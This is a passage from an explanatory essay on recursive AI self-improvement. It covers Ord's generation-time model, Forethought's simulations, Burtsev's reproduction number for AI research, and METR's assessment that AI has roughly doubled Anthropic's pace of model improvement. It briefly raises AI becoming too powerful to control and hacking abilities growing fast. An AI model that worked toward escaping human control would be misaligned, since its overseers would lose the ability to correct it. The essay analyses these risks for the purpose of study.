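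Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry could advance rapidly while messier fields moved slowly. They don't expect a clean split between fast and slow fields, and they think the split may not last. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover how to learn efficiently from a few examples, which could quickly improve its other abilities too. Davidson and Reed's disagreement about data is largely about how soon this would happen.

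Like Chollet's objection, a narrow acceleration would weaken premise 6 for a while, but it would offer little protection in computer security. Hacking is one of the abilities that could improve quickly, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

### Growth spurts

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a temporary acceleration, or "growth spurt". Suppose a training process uses 90 units of computing power on a step that AI can improve and 10 on a step that it can't. AI takes a year to halve the computing power needed for the first step, and each further halving takes 79% as long as the one before.

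| Halving of the first step's cost | Time it takes | Average monthly gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 5.1% |
| Second | 9.5 months | 5.7% |
| Third | 7.6 months | 5.8% |
| Fourth | 6 months | 5.3% |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 4.3% |
| Sixth | 3.8 months | 3.1% |

Overall progress speeds up for nearly two and a half years and then slows down, even though AI improves the first step faster and faster throughout. The total cost can never fall below 10 units, so the whole process becomes at most ten times as efficient. Amdahl's law applies here to the algorithms, as it did earlier to the researchers.

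A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving reaches a limit. If a piece of training code already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further.

During the first two years, someone who saw only the overall figures could easily mistake the spurt in the table for the start of an intelligence explosion. Another spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the step that was limiting progress, and several spurts in a row might look much like continuous acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to record which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run, than in designing new kinds of model.

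## How long each round takes and where improvement stops

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips, data and AI workers has to wait for results. The power-law model behind *r* leaves out this delay because it is a continuous equation, in which every gain in efficiency instantly produces more research. In practice, an improvement speeds up research only after the laboratory has tested it, built it into a new system and started using that system.

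Ord calls the length of one round of the feedback loop its generation time, a term he takes from population growth, epidemics and nuclear physics. In Fermi's nuclear reactor, a few delayed neutrons lengthened the average generation time, which made the reaction grow far more slowly. A round of AI development can last months or years, so its length could matter at least as much for how fast AI improves.

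### Solomonoff's shrinking intervals

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) gave an early model of self-improving AI, in which AI systems help to make computing cheaper. At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, a doubling would take two years. The same money would then buy more artificial computer scientists, shortening the next doubling further.

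His equations reach infinity after about 11 years if each year's budget could buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, and after 4.6 years if the budget is ten times as large.

Ord gives a simpler version, in which each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the total is:

*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

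Infinitely many doublings fit into four years only because each takes half as long as the one before. The tenth would take about a day and a half, the twentieth two minutes and the thirtieth a tenth of a second. People or machines would have to design, manufacture and install faster chips in each of these intervals.

### Two conditions for infinite growth

Ord proves that this kind of shrinkage is essential. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability they bring. Capability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

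- **The Zeno condition:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof considers three cases. If the Zeno condition fails, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the boundlessness condition fails, capability never passes a certain level, however many rounds there are. If both hold, capability passes any level you choose after a finite number of rounds, all of which finish before the date to which the rounds' finishing times converge.

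An endless series of rounds can finish in a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit. If they last 1 year, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is about 1.64 years.

The size of each gain matters much less than how long each round takes, as two examples from Ord show. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Capability reaches infinity in finite time in the second example but not in the first.

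Whether growth ever reaches infinity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Starting from a capability of 1, the first process grows to a number with 620 digits in just over two years, though it never reaches infinity. The second has grown to only about 3 by then and takes a century to reach infinity. Over the next few years, the first is far more worrying.

### Accelerating with rounds of fixed length

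If every round takes the same time, or if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, the Zeno condition fails and growth cannot reach infinity by any particular date. It can still be faster than exponential. In Ord's example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold by the end of the first year and 80-million-fold by the end of the second.

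In the power-law model, by contrast, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Other continuous equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every point in time, though only in a narrow range of cases. Once Ord includes the length of each round, a strong feedback loop normally produces this intermediate kind of growth.

Shrinking doubling times don't prove that growth will diverge either. In the monthly example, capability takes about seven months to double at the initial rate and 17 days at the rate reached after two years, but each round still lasts a month. Ord therefore treats an *r* above 1, measured over a limited period, as only limited evidence of divergence. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

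### From seconds to decades

AI development has several loops that run at very different speeds. The figures below come mainly from Ord and from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

| What the loop improves | Typical length of a round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a fixed model | Seconds to hours | Testing each new version |
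| Post-training | Much less than three months | Making practice data and training on it |
| Pre-training | About three months for the run itself | Processing the training data |
| Chip designs | Many months | Adapting factories and making enough chips |
| The number of chip factories | Years | Construction |
| The basic technology of chip making | Up to decades | Developing and proving new machines |

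The fastest loops are the least likely to keep improving for long on their own. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about four hours a round, but its underlying model never changed. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own harness to run out of improvements quickly unless something else also gets better.

Pre-training matters more, and its rounds have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010, and companies have been using the extra time to train bigger models. This growth seems to have a limit. Epoch AI also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 if the trend continued.

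If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this choice to estimate how much retraining would slow a fully automated software loop. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company uses a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

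Retraining delays progress more if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and three doublings of efficiency double the pace. If every improvement took effect at once, the modelled level of software would reach infinity in five months. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days and ten months if it lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes three months, but warns that post-training gains, which the simulation leaves out, could allow a faster one.

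Both calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter, and Ord's objection applies to that assumption. On Forethought's central figures, cutting a run from 90 days to one would take about six and a half halvings, and each halving requires six doublings of efficiency. That comes to 39 doublings, or a gain of about half a trillionfold, and Forethought estimates that software could improve only about a trillionfold in total. Training runs of a few weeks look achievable, but runs of a few minutes would probably require an entirely different way of building AI.

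Other steps also take a minimum amount of time. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIs doing research at superhuman speed must wait for large experiments to finish, and that chip manufacturing cannot speed up indefinitely.

### What happens when rounds stop shrinking

If there is a minimum generation time, an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Ord sketches a case in which every round multiplies capability by the same factor:

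1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose every round doubles efficiency, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, efficiency would go to infinity at month 60. With it, efficiency at month 60 is about 65,000 times its starting value and keeps doubling every month, compared with once in the first year.

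A minimum time per round prevents a singularity, and progress would stop accelerating in the fifth year. By then, each year would bring as much progress as twelve years at the initial rate, so the end of acceleration would not mean that the situation had become manageable.

### Ceilings far above human ability

The last phase depends on how high the ceiling is. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note, measures the distance in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It estimates the remaining room for improvement from three sources:

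- Better software could raise effective compute about 10^12-fold.
- Better chips could raise it about 200-fold with today's kind of technology, and about a millionfold near the physical limit on the energy needed to erase a bit of information.
- More chips could raise it about 100,000-fold using solar power on Earth, and another billionfold using all the energy the sun gives off.

The software figure starts from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 calculations over 30 years of learning. Forethought compares this with a hypothetical AI model that takes 10^29 calculations to train, 100,000 times as many. It then adds room for improvement beyond the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives studying any one subject and often learn from poor material. An AI system could also share what it knows directly with its copies, whereas people have to put it into words. The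 comparison with the brain gives some support for the factor of 100,000, but the estimate of further improvement is mostly guesswork.

Developers may also run out of ways to match today's models with less computation before they run out of ways to achieve more with the same amount. Forethought notes that nobody will ever train a human-level system with the computation a large language model uses to produce a single fragment of text. This matters for generation time because shorter training runs depend on matching existing models with less computation.

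Progress could stop well before these physical limits. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network much worse than the best possible learning algorithm. Ord adds that training data leaves out a lot of what people know, especially things they find hard to put into words. Two intelligence explosions that started from different systems might therefore end at different levels, and neither would have to come close to perfect reasoning.

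Genewein and colleagues describe a ceiling of this kind, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on the same amount of text, all of it from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. AI systems might have to discover new concepts from observation and check them against the physical world, so their progress would depend on how fast experiments can be run.

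Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will level off near human ability, at least when groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, run it faster and let its copies share what they learn. A million copies of an AI system that is a good researcher might do what no human laboratory could, even if no copy was cleverer than the original.

Even at the low end of Forethought's range, software would improve a millionfold after AI takes over AI research before reaching a ceiling. Forethought suggests, using a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that this improvement could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers to 30 million. The original researchers would match the top human experts and think 30 times as fast as people, while the later ones would be well beyond those experts and think 120 times as fast. A ceiling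 protects people only if AI reaches it before becoming too powerful to control, and there is little reason to expect that it will.

### One record on three scales

Whether progress looks "linear" or "explosive" also depends on how people measure capability. The table illustrates this with an imaginary chess program whose Elo rating rises by 400 points every year. Ignoring draws, each yearly gain multiplies the program's odds of beating its original version by ten.

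| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off. All three columns describe the same program, and Ord sees no obvious reason to treat any one of them as the true measure of its ability.

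Steady progress can even look like a singularity on some scales. If a system succeeds at 90% of its tasks and improves by one percentage point a month, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 20 in five months and to 100 in nine. In the tenth month the average becomes infinite because the system has stopped failing, though its intelligence need not have changed dramatically.

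METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kind of task tested, however long the task took. The system might still be bad at learning new skills or inventing things.

Changing the scale doesn't always remove a singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm, so researchers can test for divergence using either Elo ratings or the odds behind them. But the choice of scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Claims that AI progress is "only linear" or "already explosive" therefore mean little unless they specify the scale. It is safer to ask how long AI takes to gain a specific ability that matters.

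### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay and ceilings in a single model. It gives AI research a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ now stands for how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, R_AI is 0.75, so the effect of a small extra improvement fades over later rounds. If the company gets better at using its AI systems' ideas and χ rises to 0.8, R_AI becomes 1.2 and the effect grows.

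In this model, more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R_AI. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that a loop has passed the threshold, and a loop that has just passed it may look ordinary. R_AI can also exceed 1 for a whole industry when it is below 1 for each company. If two companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 on their own, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's improvements, their joint R_AI is 1.1. This is a version of Hanson's picture of shared innovations in which the sharing itself makes growth self-amplifying.

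However much research a company does, the effect of an extra improvement can grow no faster than ln(R_AI) divided by the length of a round. With an R_AI of 2 and six-month rounds, the effect can double at most once every six months. Burtsev and Ord both find that faster growth than this requires shorter rounds.

The amplification also ends as ideas run out. Burtsev's main scenarios have a fixed ceiling, and progress gets harder as AI approaches it, until R_AI falls below 1. He places AGI (AI with broadly human-level ability) halfway to the ceiling and ASI (superintelligence) 80% of the way.

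| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When *a* is 0.5, R_AI never reaches 1, yet ASI still arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Stronger feedback shortens the period after AGI much more than the period before it, so the years before AGI could be fairly normal and people could then have very little time before ASI.

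The dates are weak predictions, because Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts, and the 72 years follow from his choice of ceiling and of how steeply progress gets harder. He says that no direct data yet establish how strong the feedback is, how quickly χ rises, or how quickly research gets harder. He also fixes the delay at half a year in these scenarios, so they do not test what would happen if AI shortened the rounds. To find out whether a real loop has passed the threshold, researchers would have to measure whether each gain in AI's research ability makes the next gain easier.

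### A decade of progress in a year

Ord's theorem is a strong argument against literal singularities, because it needs only the modest assumption that a round of AI development has some minimum length. It has much less bearing on safety. Ord points out that AI could speed up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, so that every year brought a decade of progress at the human pace.

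Forethought's simulations of a fully automated software loop assume a ceiling on software improvement and a fixed stock of chips. On its central assumptions, automation at first makes software improve eight times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024. Since software accounted for about half of AI progress in that period, this is about four times the overall pace. The returns, *r*, start at 1.2 and fall steadily as software approaches its ceiling, dropping below 1 once software has improved roughly 70-fold. Progress then stops accelerating but is still fast.

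Averaging over many guesses about *r*, the ceiling and the initial jump, Forethought finds about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. It does not trust the exact figures, which assume that nobody pauses to check whether the systems are safe. Still, the model produces large speed-ups even though infinite growth is impossible in it.

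Solomonoff drew the same distinction in 1985, writing that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He expected growth of at least 100-fold instead, which he compared to the world receiving relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. At a tenth of that speed, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress while a company spent three months examining a new model.

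## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI is probably the main reason. METR, the research organisation that measures AI time horizons, concluded this after spending eleven weeks inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far of how strong the feedback loop has become, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

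### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens and access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

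METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the ECI to put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
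| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year, 1.9 times the earlier pace. The figure for all developers is lower, and METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

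The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to broader abilities. Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of public models, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

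METR's findings at Anthropic amount to partial RSI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

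### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's competitors may have gone through the same acceleration earlier, but because of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time these models arrived.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models caused that earlier change. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had before. Each company sped up once, so the field as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

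This is a good argument, because it explains both changes with one cause, and AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the first. METR accepts part of it, saying that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration that continues today to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't tell how well the evidence answers the objection.

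A single unusually large model could also distort the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Opus. The analysis suggests that later models might return to a slower pace if Mythos Preview's extra size explains the jump in its scores. It adds that Anthropic may optimise more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests.

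dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test the idea of a jump. The data fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had rejected the idea that there was *only* a jump, and dprkay's version agrees, but it gives a smaller lasting acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic's recent unreleased models make that much harder to argue, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised even some people who follow the subject closely.

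### Redactions and incentives

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove details that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Researchers need much the same figures to estimate the returns to research and the effect of a fixed supply of chips.

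The missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. But publishing it would let other researchers look for mistakes, instead of having to rely on METR's judgement as they do now.

The investigation had other weaknesses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

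In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Eryk Salvaggio notes that the findings came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, in which the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A product that helps build its own successor appeals to investors. Salvaggio also says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which could suggest that the company paid for it, but the Associated Press reports that METR does not accept compensation for its work.

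In August, though, Anthropic had played down the speed-up in a public document, saying that AI had sped up its work a good deal but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used one of the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97.

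Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace, so the company had reasons to report a low number as well as a high one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The conflicting incentives are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they don't show whether the published figures are too high or too low.

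### What Claude does at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

Anthropic gives every new model the same engineering test. The model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

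This is strong evidence that Claude can outperform people at a clearly defined optimisation task. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times as fast, since engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains them. When AlphaEvolve sped up one important part of Gemini's training code by 23%, total training time fell by 1%.

Claude has also improved at the most open-ended coding tasks, where its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take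 two to three days.

The most ambitious example is a research project on weak supervision, which aimed to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will face this problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

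Two human researchers, working for roughly a week, closed about 23% of the gap between the weak and strong models' scores, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. For example, if the weak model had scored 60% and the strong one 80%, the humans' method would have scored 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. Working in parallel, they put in a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people would work about 80 hours in a normal week, roughly a tenth as many.

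People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which are a large part of the difficulty of research. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Still, the agents did far more than carry out a plan people gave them, and the project is some of the best evidence that AI can run a whole investigation once people have set a measurable goal.

### Choosing the next experiment

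Anthropic has also tested Claude's research taste. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and had them suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

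Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor decision, so the 64% doesn't show that the model usually makes better decisions than people. The improvement from one model to the other is more informative.

A study in the summer of 2026 had a less favourable result. Researchers asked AI agents to investigate questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without showing them the papers. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. According to Salvaggio, the agents could build the software for an experiment but otherwise did very badly. They responded poorly to feedback and kept going with approaches that had clearly failed.

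Claude Opus 5.5 came out after that study, so newer models may do better. The study and Anthropic's test also measure different things. An agent could be very good at picking the next step and still not realise that it should abandon the whole project. Salvaggio argues more broadly that developers have trained models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and success on those tasks may not carry over to the rest of research.

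### How much faster people work

To connect these tests to the pace of progress, we need to know the uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI.

Anthropic itself thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely, because it would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

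In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on AI use and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing how long people take with and without AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025 and found that AI made them 20% slower. That trial is now badly out of date. METR started a larger one in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the people who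 probably benefited most were missing. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

The amount of code engineers produce isn't a reliable measure of the speed-up either. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code had taken up half of an engineer's time and now took an eighth as long, the engineer would work only 1.8 times as fast overall, by Amdahl's law.

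Some of the extra code is also less valuable than the code people would have written anyway. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's normal work.

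Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, according to METR's *Notes*. In another METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An uplift of 2 or 3 at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 would fit most of this evidence, but nobody has measured it well.

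### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, approached the question from the other direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She started from METR's finding that progress has doubled and asked how much faster researchers must be working to produce that result.

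Progress comes from better software and more training compute. AI has sped up only the software part, so the pace of software progress must have more than doubled. If each part had been contributing one unit of progress a year and compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three to raise the total from two units to four. Cotra estimates software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR is unsure about both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

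Next, she assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important to software research, and that each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. In the formula for research effort, this means σ is 1, so effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If AI increases only labour, doubling research effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

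Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. A faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. For example, suppose efficiency used to triple each year and has improved at twice that rate for four months. It is now 1.44 times as high as it would have been at the old rate. If each further gain has become harder in the same proportion, the laboratory needs 1.44 times as much research effort as before and, because of the square root, about 2.1 times as much labour. To keep the doubled pace, the original fourfold uplift must have grown to more than eightfold.

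Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10, and notes that Anthropic staff now informally report about 12. She compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since a larger team has to divide up the work and coordinate.

Each step is reasonable, but the errors multiply. The table applies the same reasoning to different overall speed-ups, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that software and compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's weights for research effort, which are two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour.

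| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, compute two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

METR said it would not be surprised by an overall pace of either 1.3 or 3 times, so Cotra's method can give almost anything from a modest uplift to an incredible one. The result also depends on σ. If σ is 0.71 instead of 1, tripling research effort takes about 22 times the labour, and if σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough.

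If an uplift of 27 seems implausible, then either the overall pace has not doubled or something besides faster researchers must be helping. One obvious possibility is that researchers are choosing better experiments, which would make each one more valuable. A model that multiplies only human labour leaves out this effect.

The staff reports of a 12-fold uplift are weak support because they have the same problem as the earlier poll. Cotra calls her figure of ten very uncertain. Her main point is that if AI has doubled overall progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. This depends only on the first two steps and is considerably more likely to be right than the figure of ten.

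She also warns that the acceleration could compound. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on whether each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce an even faster gain. A single measurement of the current pace can't show whether this will happen.

### Why a doubled pace need not sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out in September, estimated this part of the loop directly. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

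*returns to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1*

They set the first at 1. For the third, they used the historical relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), a model's score rises by roughly 6.5 points. The missing quantity must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

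This is because gaining a point takes about 15% more efficiency, and with returns of 1, it takes 15% more research effort to keep finding improvements at the same rate after that gain. If the extra point supplies that much effort by itself, the loop can keep going without outside help. Otherwise, the company has to make up the difference with more people or chips.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They took the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll as an upper estimate of how much more productive research had become over those 16 points:

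*4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09*

That is a gain of 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required about a ten- to twelvefold uplift. Anthropic staff now informally report an uplift in that range, but they are using more capable models, so it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

This fits METR's finding better than it may seem to, because a loop can make progress much faster without being able to sustain the acceleration by itself. In logarithms, the fourfold uplift gives the loop a strength of 0.56. One unit of progress from outside inputs, such as new staff and chips, leads to another 0.56 units through AI's help with research. Those lead to 0.32 more, then 0.18, and so on. The total is:

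*1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3*

So if outside inputs kept growing at their old rates, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its old pace. The table applies the same model to other uplifts over those 16 points.

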